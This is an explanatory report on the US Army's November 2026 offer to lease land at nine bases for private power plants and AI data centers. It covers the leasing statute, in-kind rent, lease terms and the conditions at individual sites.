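# The US Army's plan for private AI data centers on nine military bases

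## What the Army offered in November 2026

In November 2026 the US Army invited companies to lease land on nine of its bases and build power plants there, preferably with commercial data centers beside them. The Army posted the request for proposals (DACA27-1-27-0015900), dated November 19, on SAM.gov, the federal contracting site, on November 23. The winning bidder for each site would pay for, own and run the project. Bids are due on January 18, 2027, so the Army has not yet chosen any developers or signed any leases, and construction has not begun.

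*Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists all nine bases, each in a different state. Five mainly house or train troops: Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. The other four store or make munitions and equipment: Sierra Army Depot in California, Tooele Army Depot in Utah, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky.

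### Why a developer might want Army land

A data center is a building full of computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment they need. In an AI data center, most of the computers are racks of specialized chips that train large AI models or run them for users, and they draw far more electricity for their size than ordinary servers do. The industry therefore usually measures a data center by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW), rather than by floor space. CoStar, a property-data firm, equates 100 MW with the needs of at least 100,000 households, or about a kilowatt each. The term "hyperscale", used for very large data centers built for cloud computing or AI, also applies from roughly 100 MW. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026), the fullest account of the Army's request, mentions a 10-gigawatt (10,000 MW) campus that the developer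 SB Energy has proposed in Ohio.

Power on that scale is hard to get. A company can often put up a data center faster than a utility can add the power plants and transmission lines to supply it, and the neighbors may share the cost. Defense One's *The Army wants to build a better data center* describes a grid struggling to keep up and communities near data centers facing higher electricity prices. One way to avoid the wait is behind-the-meter power, which a customer generates and uses on its own site, so it never passes through the meter that measures what the customer takes from the public grid. When the Army first asked for data center bids, in January 2026, it wanted plans for at least 100 MW of behind-the-meter generation, according to the procurement consultancy Strategic Partnerships. Bidders also had to show how they would scale up to supply the whole site within five years of signing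 a lease.

If a data center must make its own electricity, waste matters more. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total electricity the data center uses ÷ electricity its computers use

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every watt reached a computer. The Army has set a target of 1.15 or less for the hyperscale facilities it might host, J News Network reports. At 1.15, a site with 100 MW of computers needs 115 MW, and the extra 15 MW goes to cooling, conversion losses, lighting and other overhead. At 1.5, the same computers would need 150 MW, which would require another 35 MW of generation on the base.

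The Army also has plenty of land suited to data centers. A large campus with its own power plant can take up hundreds of acres, and the developer wants them close to a transmission line and a gas pipeline but far from people who will hear the turbines. Most of the tracts now on offer are connected to the local grid, and gas mains run nearby, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. On the web page for its investment program, the U.S. Army advertises "thousands of acres of secure, underutilized land" that private companies would find hard to acquire elsewhere.

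The Army is offering to lease the land, not sell it. The request covers non-excess land, a term from federal property law for land the Army is not using now but wants to keep. Excess land is land an agency no longer needs to own, and declaring it excess starts the process of disposing of it. The Army can lease non-excess land to a private tenant under what it calls an enhanced use lease, which in this case would run for 25 years with a possible extension.

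### What companies may propose

The Army prefers a power plant and a commercial data center together on one campus. It will also accept a bid for a power plant alone, but not for a data center alone: "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

This order of preference makes sense for the Army as landlord. A power plant on the base can keep the base running through a blackout, and the Army wants at least 14 days of that backup. A data center with no plant beside it doesn't help the base in a blackout, and it adds very large demand to the local grid the rest of the time. An Army official also told Defense One, in discussing the earlier data center sites, that making the centers generate their own power was a way to address community concerns early.

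The name most people will know, "the Army's data center plan", is slightly misleading, because a power plant is the only part that every bid must contain. If all the acceptable bids were for power plants alone, the rules would let the Army lease land on all nine bases without getting a single data center. A data center company with no experience of generating electricity has to learn the business or find a partner before the deadline.

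Private companies, public bodies and nonprofits may all bid. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) reports that a project must be viable without any contribution from the Army, a condition that will probably reduce the number of bidders. The winner is responsible for financing, permits, design, construction, operation, security and maintenance, and must remove the plant and restore the land when the project ends.

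Site tours at the nine bases run from November 30 to December 17, 2026. Bidders should send questions by January 6, 2027, since the Army may not consider later ones, and bids are due by 5 p.m. Eastern time on January 18. That gives a company eight weeks from the posting to see the land, choose a technology, arrange financing and perhaps find a tenant for the computers. The timetable is short, though long by this program's standards. In June the Army allowed two weeks for bids on power plants, and a May request for mineral-processing plants closed after five days.

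Accounts differ on when bidding opened. The Michigan radio station WHMI, carrying a Fox report, gives the date as November 20. EconoTimes is more precise, dating the document November 19 and the SAM.gov notice November 23.

### An invitation to bid, and what it commits the Army to

A request for proposals binds the Army to very little. In its May request for mineral-processing plants, reproduced in SamSearch's *Enhanced Use Lease for Mineral Processing Facilities* (2026), the Army reserves the right to change or suspend any of the terms, to reject every proposal at any time before an award, and to cancel the process "in whole or in part". It may also choose a bidder who does not offer the most valuable rent. The May and November requests share a numbering prefix, rest on the same leasing statute, and give the tenant nearly the same duties, from design through decommissioning. The Army is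 unlikely to have given up the rights it reserved in May for the November projects, which are much larger and more contentious.

Winning a bid is only an early step toward building a data center. In its earlier data center round, the Army began with conditional selections, which gave the chosen companies exclusive negotiations but no lease. In March 2026 it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Neither lease was final eight months later, WHMI reported.

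Private tenants would build the data centers with their own money, if the Army likes their bids and the two sides can agree on a lease. The Defense Department would build nothing on the nine bases. Much of the coverage overstates the plan. Wilkins's headline refers to the Army's "plan to build" data centers, although the article beneath it describes the offer to developers accurately enough. Political Wire's *Pentagon Eyes Army Bases for New Data Centers* (2026) repeats a line from the broadcaster NewsNation that the department is "eyeing plans to build" on the bases. One version of the headline on Udinmwen's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026) had the Army "handing out land", but the land stays federal and the tenant pays rent for it. ServerNews goes furthest, reporting that Carlyle and CyrusOne were already carrying out projects on military land, when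 in November they had only the right to negotiate.

### The Strategic Capital Initiative

The November request is part of the Army's Strategic Capital Initiative, which aims to get private investors to pay for things the Army wants but Congress has not funded, or has not funded fast enough. In the program's founding document, reproduced in HigherGov's *U.S. Army Enterprise Strategic Capital Partnership*, the Army wrote that it "cannot rely solely on annual congressional appropriations" to modernize.

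The launch is best dated to February 27, 2026, when an Army contracting office posted the founding document, a call for ideas. *U.S. Army RFI Seeks Industry Input and Partnerships to Accelerate Enterprise Modernization* (Emerson, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the same date. Some sources date the launch to March because the public announcement, *Army Strategic Capital Initiatives* (U.S. Army, 2026), came out on March 2 and describes the call as issued "today".

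The Army asked for ideas in six areas:

- energy resilience, meaning independent power grids and energy storage on bases
- the "organic industrial base", which is the Army's name for its own 23 depots, arsenals and ammunition plants
- logistics and supply chains, with more automation
- advanced manufacturing, including AI and robotics
- "real assets and facilities utilization", or leasing out non-excess land for projects such as data centers and industrial parks
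- critical minerals, with processing on Army land

This call was a request for information, an earlier and looser step than a request for proposals. Companies could not win anything by answering, but they could influence what came next. The Army told them that it would build later solicitations around the best ideas and that the author of such an idea would hold "a commanding advantage" in the competition. It received more than 200 responses. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told reporters on May 28 that officials had narrowed them down to about 120 that they could carry out, with about 20 in various stages of execution, Defense One reported. Col. John Oliver, an aide to the deputy under secretary who runs the program, said that more than 95 percent came from vendors the Army had never worked with, and he named FedEx and the investment firm Apollo among the respondents.

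At this stage the Army was open to almost any kind of deal, and said it could be a customer, a co-investor, a landlord or some combination. Its web page gives an invented example set at Blue Grass Army Depot, one of the nine bases in the November request. In the example, a private equity firm leases 400 acres and spends $70 million on a battery factory. The Army puts in $30 million of appropriated money and agrees to buy 30 percent of the batteries. The firm covers the market rent on the land by having a construction company modernize the depot's railhead.

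The November request is much less generous. It drops the $30 million, since projects must now be viable without Army money. The Army keeps only the landlord's role from the example, including the preference for rent in useful goods and services over cash. This narrows a broad idea about co-investment to the version that costs the Army least. The request does not offer the risk-sharing that developers might have hoped for after reading the spring material.

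The first formal round came in May. The U.S. Army's *Army announces next phase of its strategic capital initiatives* (2026) sets out leases for processing critical minerals at three depots: neodymium at Tobyhanna in Pennsylvania, lithium at Red River in Texas and rare earth elements at Tooele. It also lists four joint production projects with industry, including one at Pine Bluff Arsenal. So the Army was already marketing Tooele and Pine Bluff to other kinds of tenants six months before it offered land there for power plants and data centers.

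The second round, on June 15, focused on electricity. Shortly before, Oliver had told Defense One that energy looked like the next thing to pursue, based on responses to the call. The U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026) offers land for commercial power plants at seven installations in Maryland, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The plants would normally sell electricity to the grid and would supply the base during an outage. The offer did not include data centers, and each developer had to find its own buyer for the electricity.

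J News Network counts November as the third round and the broadest, and the count is right if it includes only rounds within the initiative. The Army's data center leasing predates the initiative. Defense One lists data center proposals for four bases (Fort Bliss, Dugway, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg) among the viable responses to the call for ideas, but the dates don't fit that account very well. The Army had asked for data center bids in January, and DefenseScoop gives the deadline as February 23, four days before the call went out. The Army appears to have started leasing land for data centers separately and brought that work under the initiative later.

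The November request is new mostly because it combines the two earlier ones. In January the Army asked for data centers that would bring their own power, and in June it asked for power plants that would have to find customers. In November it required a power plant and preferred that a data center be built with it. This could solve the June developers' problem, because a hyperscale data center next door would be a very steady buyer of electricity. It is a guess that the Army reasoned this way, but the fit is close, and it agrees with the Army's advice in the spring that proposals serving several of the six areas at once would be the most competitive.

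### The orders behind it

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure." Under the order, CoStar reports, three departments (Energy, Interior and Defense) must find suitable federal land, simplify environmental reviews and hold competitions for leases to projects of 100 MW or more. An Army spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop that the Army's January request supported the order. The request also set 100 MW as its minimum for on-site generation.

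The order revoked an earlier one from the Biden administration, under which the Defense and Energy departments were also to lease federal sites to private companies for advanced AI data centers. DefenseScoop points out one difference, which is that the Biden order tied the data centers to renewable power. The Army's November list of acceptable technologies includes natural gas turbines and advanced nuclear reactors as well as batteries and solar.

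The Army's power to lease the land comes from section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets the military departments lease out non-excess property, not from either president's order. The Army cited both the statute and the 2025 order when it announced its choices for Fort Bliss and Dugway in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. In the November request, it cites the statute again, along with the aim of earning a better financial return from its land, according to EconoTimes. The distinction matters most for the bids the Army likes less, such as a power plant with no data center attached. Such a plant doesn't fit easily under an order about data centers, but the Army can still lease land for it under the statute.

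The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 and a national security memorandum of June 2026 are part of the same policy background, but the leases do not depend on either. The Army could have made the November offer under the statute alone. If a later president revoked the 2025 order, that would not by itself cancel leases the Army had already signed.

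## How the leases work and what the Army is paid

Any lease on the nine bases has to follow section 2667 of the U.S. Code, which covers leases of military land that is not in use. The law leaves most decisions to the Secretary of the Army, including how long a lease runs and whether the government can cancel it, but the Army can't accept less than the land's market rent.

### What the law allows

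The Secretary can lease land that the Army controls, that is not excess property and that is "not for the time needed for public use". The Secretary must also consider the lease advantageous to the United States, and its terms good for the national defense or the public interest. Few proposals would fail this test, because either purpose is enough and the Secretary judges both.

By default, a lease can't last more than five years and must let the Secretary revoke it at any time. The Secretary can waive either restriction if doing so would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Developers need a longer term to build anything large, and the Army has signaled that it will allow this by advertising leases of 25 and 50 years. It is less certain that the Army will also give up the power to revoke, which matters just as much because a bank is unlikely to lend hundreds of millions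 of dollars against a power plant if the Army can take back the land at any time. A lease may give the tenant the first right to buy the land if the government revokes the lease in order to sell it, but this doesn't protect the tenant if the Army simply wants the land back.

The Army must choose tenants competitively if a lease runs for more than a year or is worth more than $100,000. The Secretary can skip competition when it is unobtainable or would defeat the public benefit of the lease, but the Army has not tried to do so here. The rent must be at least fair market value "as determined by the Secretary". Congress exempted schools and land on closing bases from this minimum, but neither exemption applies to a data center on a working base.

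Congress also barred leases that commit the Army to paying more than $500,000 a year, whether to rent back a building on the land or for anything else. Without that cap, the Army could have a tenant put up a building and rent it back for decades without asking Congress for the construction money.

### From bid to lease

The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) set out the procedure in January, and the Army reused most of the wording in June. Bidders had to mark out the acreage they wanted, which could be all or part of the land at one or more bases. DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* adds that they had to list the utilities the project would need and submit a security plan. They also had to offer a rent, probably without knowing the minimum, because the Army described the appraisal that would set it as still "to be completed".

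The Army has broad discretion in judging the bids. In January it reserved the right to overlook defects in a proposal, ask a bidder for more information, and choose winners from the initial bids. It could also divide a base among several bidders if their tracts didn't overlap.

Next, the Army conditionally selects developers. In the first data center round, this took about a month, from the February 23 deadline to the announcement on March 26. The June round for power plants took longer, and the Army did not pick three developers for six bases until late September, as Patel (2026) reported in *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*. At a pace similar to these rounds, the Army would announce its choices for the nine bases between mid-February and mid-April 2027.

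The chosen developer then negotiates with the Army alone. The January terms strongly favored the Army. By submitting a bid, a company accepted everything in the request and in two sample documents, a Business Terms Agreement and a lease. The Army warned bidders that substantive lease terms were "not subject to further negotiation", and that it would settle any conflict between the documents at its "sole and absolute discretion". But it kept the right to reopen the rent after choosing a winner if it thought the offer deserved "further refinement or enhancement". If the developer objected, its main recourse was to walk away.

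The long talks with Carlyle and CyrusOne may mean the Army concedes more in private than it advertised, though appraisals and environmental studies could also explain much of their length.

The Business Terms Agreement appears to be the preliminary document, which settles the commercial terms before the parties sign the lease. The Army attached samples of both documents again to its June request, *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease (“EUL”) Opportunity Commercial Power Generation* (2026), so it probably expects both from the November winners.

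Before a lease is signed, the Army also has to set the minimum rent through an appraisal. The developer has to complete the environmental review and a report on the existing condition of the land, according to Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, a note from the law firm Perkins Coie. For larger leases, the Army also has to report to the armed services committees of both houses of Congress before signing. The threshold is a yearly value of $750,000, according to the summary of the U.S. Code's *Real Property Transactions* section.

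Construction starts after these steps. The statute lets a tenant build to commercial rather than military standards, as long as the buildings' protection against attack suits their use and location. The January and June terms also required the tenant to follow state and local law, including building codes.

### What the tenant owns, pays for and removes

The United States keeps ownership of the land, and the tenant owns and pays for everything it builds there. If a turbine fails or a server hall burns down, the tenant bears the loss. The tenant would normally insure against such losses, and its lenders will almost certainly require it to.

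In January the Army required each project to be viable "without any commitment or contribution, monetary or otherwise", and the November request has a similar condition. The lack of a commitment may be harder on bidders than the lack of a contribution. A developer usually persuades a bank to lend by showing it a long contract with a customer, such as a cloud company that has agreed to take the whole building for 15 years, and under this condition a bidder can't present the Army as that customer.

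The $500,000 cap is also too small to support a 100 MW plant. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, it would buy about 8,300 megawatt-hours a year, or slightly less than 1 MW running around the clock. The Army could still buy electricity or computing under a separate contract, but a bid has to be financially viable without one. Doran and colleagues describe such purchases as subject to federal procurement rules, which have their own requirements for security, record-keeping and audits.

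The developer therefore has to find private customers, and the Army seems content with that. Lt. Col. Marty Meiners, an Army spokesman, told CoStar for *Pentagon’s real estate mission* that developers at Fort Bliss and Dugway could sell any capacity left after the Army received its rent in kind.

The tenant has to return the land to its prior condition before the lease expires, J News Network reports, so it must finish any demolition within the term. In a private ground lease, where a company builds on land it rents, the landlord often takes over the buildings at the end. Doran and colleagues note that restoration duties and the landlord's inspection rights are typically more limited in private leases. An Army tenant has to plan for a last year or two of demolition bills with little or no income, and can't count on selling the buildings where they stand.

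The tenant also needs a good report on the land's condition at the start of the lease. At an old munitions depot, that report could be worth a lot of money because it helps to distinguish the tenant's pollution from the Army's.

A tenant that restores the land also removes the power plant that is supposed to keep the base running when the grid fails. Unless the Army extends the lease or arranges a replacement, the base loses its backup power when demolition starts, perhaps a year or two before it gets its land back.

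### Twenty-five years or fifty

Lease lengths differ across the three rounds. The Army offered 50-year leases for data centers in January and for power plants in June. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, described the June figure as the typical starting term. Newsweek reports that the November leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension.

The Army has probably halved the lease term, from 50 years to 25. Cook was writing about the November notice itself, and the 50-year figures all come from earlier requests for different sites. We can only guess why the term changed, but the Army may have wanted the land back sooner, or a chance to renegotiate after 25 years in a market that is changing quickly.

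Halving the lease more than halves the time a tenant has to earn its money back, since construction and demolition take as long as before. Suppose that building takes three years and clearing the site takes two. A 50-year lease then leaves 45 years of operation, and a 25-year lease leaves 20. If investors put in $500 million and want a 7 percent return, the level yearly payment they need is

payment = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

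where r is the return and n the number of operating years. Over 45 years the payment is $36.7 million. Over 20 years it is $47.2 million, which is 28 percent more, and the developer has to find the extra $10.4 million from its customers or accept a lower return.

This probably overstates the harm to a data center. Its owner will replace the computers every few years anyway, and may not want a 2028 building in 2070. The harm would be greater for a power plant, especially an advanced nuclear reactor, which the Army says it will consider. US regulators license new power reactors for 40 years, and the owner would have to shut one down with much of that time left.

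Lenders calculate more cautiously than this. They can't take a mortgage on federal land, so their security is the tenant's right to occupy it and the buildings, which the tenant will eventually have to remove. Both lose value as the lease runs down. A bank will usually want its loan repaid some years before the lease ends, in case the project falls behind, so a 25-year lease might leave 15 to 17 years for repayment.

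An extension helps only if the tenant has a right to it. In January and June the Army said only that it "may consider" a renewal option if the bidder proposed one. Stav Gaon, head of securitized products research at the investment bank Academy Securities, lists extensions tied to national defense among the risks of these leases, according to CoStar. If the Army can refuse an extension for that reason, a careful lender will treat the lease as 25 years long.

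The lender also has to accept the lease as the Army wrote it. In private deals, banks commonly ask the landlord to warn them before ending the lease and to give them time to fix the tenant's default or take over the project. If the sample lease lacks those protections and the Army keeps to its January position, the developer may have to borrow less or pay more for the loan.

### Cash or kind

The Army would rather not have money. As CoStar explains, it prefers developers to build infrastructure on the base, supply electricity or provide computing power. The statute gives it a broad choice of in-kind payments:

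- maintenance, repair, improvement or environmental cleanup of Army property, whether or not the tenant's project needs it
- new buildings for the Army, or the use of buildings that belong to someone else
- utility services, with priority for keeping the base supplied when the commercial grid fails
- routine property maintenance
- refurbishment or replacement of industrial equipment on the leased land
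- other services connected with what the tenant does there

The list does not name computing, but its last item is broad enough to cover it, since running computers is what a data center does on the land. Congress added the work on industrial equipment in December 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. That option might suit Pine Bluff Arsenal better than a training base.

The rules for cash rent help explain the Army's preference. Cash rent goes into a special Treasury account, and the Army can spend it only in amounts that Congress appropriates. The Army must reserve at least half for the base that earned it, and can use the money only for certain purposes, such as repairs, construction, utilities and the cost of managing leases.

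In-kind rent avoids nearly all of this. The Army can accept it at any property it controls, so a tenant at Tooele could in principle repair a roof at Fort Hood. New buildings that the Army accepts as rent are also exempt from the usual statutory rules on military construction and on reporting real estate deals to Congress. These are large advantages for a program the Army set up because appropriations were not enough. David Fitzgerald, the deputy under secretary who runs the program, called the data center leases "a direct investment in Army priorities" in the Army's March announcement.

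The Army already charges this kind of rent in its minerals leases. Companies working with graphite, lithium, boron and two rare earth elements will pay by funding and carrying out infrastructure improvements at four bases, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Army Announces Base Lease Agreements with Critical Minerals Miners*.

The Air Force has taken the opposite approach under the same statute. In one request for data center proposals, it asked for cash rent. If the project included a power plant, it also wanted the right of first refusal on the electricity, meaning a chance to buy it before anyone else. When it offered 4,700 acres at three Alaska bases in April 2026, it again asked for cash at fair market value, CoStar reports. It cited an internal policy that it could not afford to "disregard or discount the value of any asset".

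The Air Force separates two deals that the Army combines. Its tenant pays a known sum for the land, so everyone can see what the land earned, and the Air Force decides later whether to buy the electricity at the going price. But the Air Force may have to wait for Congress before it can spend the rent, and it then has to pay for any electricity out of its budget. The Army's method gets useful things to a base sooner but makes it much harder to tell whether the Army got a good deal.

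Investors dislike in-kind rent for a similar reason. Analysts told CoStar that it makes a project's income harder to predict and value, and Gaon contrasted it with underwriting simple ground rent. A lender can model a payment of $2 million a year more easily than a duty to supply a base with electricity and some amount of computing for 25 years, because the cost of that duty depends on fuel prices, chip prices and how often the Army calls on it.

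Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told DefenseScoop that the in-kind option was "concerning" and could worsen the strain these projects put on local infrastructure and taxes.

The Army appraises the land and must also decide how much a new substation or a year of computing is worth as payment. If it values these too highly, a tenant could meet the minimum on paper while delivering less than market rent. The tenant has some reason to be honest, since Doran and colleagues warn that incomplete or inaccurate information can expose a developer to penalties under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. But that law does little to correct an honest estimate that turns out to be too high.

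Congress used to watch these leases more closely. Until 2002, the Defense Department had to report to Congress each year on the rents it received and explain each new lease, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. In 2011, Congress repealed a certification requirement for energy production leases longer than 20 years. That requirement might well have applied to a 25-year lease for a power plant.

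### How little the minimum might be

The legal minimum is probably tiny beside the cost of the projects. Take a tract of 385 acres, and assume for illustration that the land is worth $10,000 an acre and that a landlord would expect a 6 percent yearly return on it:

minimum rent = 385 acres × $10,000 × 0.06 = $231,000 a year

The price and the return are assumptions, and a real appraisal could be several times higher or lower. Even so, the rent is small compared with the smallest project the U.S. Air Force said it would accept, which was $500 million in capital spending. The yearly rent is about 0.05 percent of that sum, and 25 years of rent total $5.8 million, or just over 1 percent. A 100 MW AI data center with its own power plant would probably cost far more than $500 million, so the share would be even smaller. The shorter lease in the earlier example costs the developer about 45 times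 as much per year as this one.

A $231,000 payment in kind would also provide little. At $60 per megawatt-hour, it would cover about 39 hours of electricity for a 100 MW data center. It would not pay for much of a substation, let alone a plant that can power a base for two weeks.

Nearly everything the Army might gain depends on negotiating for more than the minimum. It has some leverage, since a developer who badly wants land near a gas main and a transmission line could afford to pay many times the appraised rent. In its January request, the Army said its objective was to "maximize the financial return", and competition between bidders would help. But the Army has reserved the right to choose a bidder who doesn't offer the most, and there would be no competition at a base that attracts only one acceptable bid.

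How much the Army is paid also depends on whether the required backup power counts as rent. EconoTimes describes lease payments and resilient energy as separate benefits of the November offer, but the statute lists utility services for grid outages among the permitted forms of payment. If the Army credits the backup power against the rent, its value could easily cover a $231,000 minimum, and the Army might receive nothing else. If the Army treats backup power as a condition of bidding, it receives the rent as well.

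The minimum rent in this example would also be well below $750,000, the level at which the Army has to report to Congress. At the same assumed land price and return, a tract would have to exceed 1,250 acres for its rent to reach that level.

The land may be appraised more than once. Some ground leases have rent resets, in which an appraiser revalues the land at intervals and the rent rises to match. CoStar reports that Gaon warned of resets to fair market value in these leases and cited past cases in which resets or expiring leases left property investors in distress. The risk is greatest where land makes up much of a property's value, as with a Manhattan office tower.

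The risk from a rent reset looks smaller on an Army base. If the 385 acres rose tenfold in value, to $100,000 an acre, the rent would go up by about $2.1 million a year, compared with the $47.2 million that the developer in the earlier example already needs to recover its investment. The increase would reduce the project's profit but would not make it fail. A reset would be more serious if the appraiser valued the land as a data center site with power already connected, because the tenant would then be paying rent on value it had created itself.

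In-kind rent can change in value even without a reset. If a lease fixes the quantity of electricity, the tenant bears any rise in fuel prices. If it fixes an amount of computing on 2028 chips, that rent could be nearly worthless by 2040. The parties could avoid both problems by fixing a dollar value and converting it to electricity or computing each year at current prices, but that would be close to charging cash.

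## The nine sites

The Army can demand more than the minimum rent only where several developers want the same land, so its lease income depends heavily on the quality of the tracts. ServerNews gives details for three bases, where some tracts have serious drawbacks. Blue Grass Army Depot has 145 hectares (about 358 acres) with a 69-kilovolt power line but no water service. Tooele Army Depot has three parcels totaling 256 hectares (633 acres), and the groundwater under one of them is polluted. Fort Bragg has three parcels totaling 156 hectares (385 acres) of undeveloped forest with a doubtful water supply.

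All of these figures come from one report in the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, which ServerNews summarized. They add up to about 1,376 acres, slightly less than the 1,384-acre tract at Fort Bliss for which the Army conditionally selected Carlyle in March. News coverage has not included the acreage at the other six bases. One headline on Udinmwen's TechRadar article puts the total for all nine at "thousands of acres", which would be true if the other six average a little over 100 acres each.

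Bidders probably know more about the sites than newspapers have reported. The Army posted more than a dozen documents with its January request for data centers, describing each base's size, resources and population, according to DefenseScoop. Companies bidding in the current round have probably received similar documents, and they can inspect the land on the site tours.

### What makes a parcel usable

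A campus with a data center and a power plant needs dry, fairly level ground, preferably in one piece. It also needs fuel, a connection to the grid, water, sewers, fiber-optic cable and a road that can carry a transformer weighing hundreds of tons.

The land the Air Force is offering at Edwards Air Force Base in California is an example of a well-served location. The base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* lists five sites, ranging from about 136 to about 567 acres. A natural gas pipeline reaches the base, and a substation with 220 kV and 500 kV equipment is just outside the fence. But a railroad divides one of the sites into pieces of 347 and 166 acres, and a developer using both would have to run any cables or pipes between them across the tracks.

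One missing item can rule out a parcel. A site with 600 acres of flat land still won't suit a gas plant if it has no gas supply. A developer can usually pay to bring in what is missing, but this takes time, and delays are expensive on a 25-year lease. If the $500 million project in the earlier example had to wait three more years for a pipeline or a water main while the lease was running, the yearly payment it needs would rise from $47.2 million to $51.2 million, not counting the cost of the pipe.

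The eight-week bidding period makes this worse, because a utility may need months to study whether it can serve a large new customer. Most bidders will have to guess what the missing connection will cost, so a careful company may prefer a base where it has less to guess.

A nearby gas pipeline is useful only if it has enough spare capacity. A 115 MW gas plant, enough for 100 MW of computers at the Army's target efficiency, burns about 23 million cubic feet a day at full output, assuming 8,500 British thermal units of gas per kilowatt-hour. That is roughly what 100,000 or more homes use on an average day. The small branch lines that heat barracks and workshops can't carry that much, so the developer needs its own connection to a main pipeline and a contract for capacity on it. ServerNews doesn't report how much spare capacity the gas mains near the tracts have or which tracts have no main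 nearby.

The size of the parcels also limits how a developer can generate power. Solar panels need about 7 acres per megawatt, so a 100 MW array would cover about 700 acres, more than the Army is offering at any of the three bases with known acreage. The array would produce that much only around midday. A gas plant needs far less land, and a small reactor may too.

The Army has presumably ruled out tracts that would interfere with its own operations. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it considers the base's mission, the effect on the community and the environment when it chooses parcels. Before the January offer, it had reduced the Fort Bliss tract for "cultural and environmental considerations". But the Army was checking whether it could spare the land, so a developer still has to find out whether it can build there.

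The table lists the reported facts for each base. "Not stated" means the coverage has no details specific to the land on offer there. The last column is an inference from each base's work, and the Army's restrictions may be tighter.

| Base | Main work | Land offered | Power line | Gas pipeline | Water supply | Contamination under the tract | Likely limits from the base's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
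| Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky | Stores munitions | About 358 acres | 69 kV | Not stated | No service | Not stated | Safe distance from explosives |
| Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas | Makes and stores munitions and protective gear | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Safe distance from explosives |
| Tooele Army Depot, Utah | Stores and ships munitions | Three parcels, about 633 acres | Not stated | Not stated | No wells on one parcel | Trichloroethylene in groundwater under one parcel | Safe distance from explosives |
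| Sierra Army Depot, California | Stores vehicles and equipment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Probably few |
| Fort McCoy, Wisconsin | Trains reserve troops | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Live fire, controlled burns |
| Fort Bragg, North Carolina | Airborne and special operations forces | Three parcels, about 385 acres | Not stated | Not stated | Doubtful | Not stated | Parachute drops, flying |
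| Fort Hood, Texas | Armored forces | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | May affect Copperas Cove | Not stated | Tank training, live fire |
| Fort Rucker, Alabama | Trains helicopter pilots | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Low flying |
| Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Ground forces and transport aircraft | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Flying, ground training |

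### The depots and the arsenal

Munitions depots have plenty of open land partly because they need it as a safety margin. Defense Department rules set a minimum distance between stored explosives and any building where people live or work who have no part in handling them. For a large quantity of munitions that could all explode at once, the distance is roughly

distance in feet = K × ∛(weight of explosives in pounds)

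where K is 40 for 100,000 pounds and 50 for 250,000 pounds. The first quantity gives about 1,860 feet and the second 3,150 feet. A circle with a radius of 3,150 feet covers about 716 acres, which is twice the size of the whole Blue Grass tract.

The Army has probably drawn the parcels to lie outside these circles. But once a data center is built and staffed, the depot can't move more explosives into a nearby bunker if that would extend the circle over the building. The Army would give up some freedom for 25 years to rearrange its stocks, and the land appraisal may not account for that loss.

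**Blue Grass Army Depot** is near Richmond in Madison County, Kentucky. It stored chemical weapons as well as ordinary munitions until the Army destroyed the last of the chemical stock in 2023, according to The Louisville Focal's *Army Seeks Developer for Hyperscale Data Center and Power Plant* (2026). Tate confirms the initial term of 25 years in *Madison County's Blue Grass Army Depot among sites considered for data center* (2026), a report for the local public radio station WEKU.

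The 69 kV line is small for this kind of project. A line's capacity is about √3 × voltage × current, so at an assumed 600 amps, a 69 kV line can carry about 72 MW and a 500 kV line about 520 MW. The depot and its neighbors may already be using part of the 72 MW. A hyperscale data center of 100 MW or more couldn't run on this line if its own power plant failed, and a 100 MW power plant without a data center couldn't sell all of its output over the line.

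This makes a combined campus, which the Army already prefers, the natural choice at Blue Grass, because it would use most of its electricity on site. But a combined campus is likely to need more water, and the tract has none. A 100 MW data center cooled by evaporation could use around a million gallons a day. Sealed cooling systems that release heat into dry air use very little water but more electricity. If dry cooling raised the PUE from the Army's target of 1.15 to 1.25, the plant would have to supply another 10 MW.

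Blue Grass is short of both water and power. A developer could make up for either shortage alone, but the cheap fix for each makes the other worse. A new water main or a larger power line would help, if a bidder can find out the cost in time.

**Tooele Army Depot**, about 35 miles southwest of Salt Lake City, stores ammunition and ships it to the armed forces. At 633 acres, the site is the largest of the three with known acreage. Its three parcels average 211 acres, and each has enough room for a data center and a gas plant.

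The ground under one parcel is polluted with trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent that can cause cancer and was once widely used to degrease metal parts. In 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency put the depot on its Superfund list of the most polluted sites. ServerNews reports that the pollution rules out drilling on that parcel. A well near a TCE plume can bring up polluted water and draw the plume toward clean ground.

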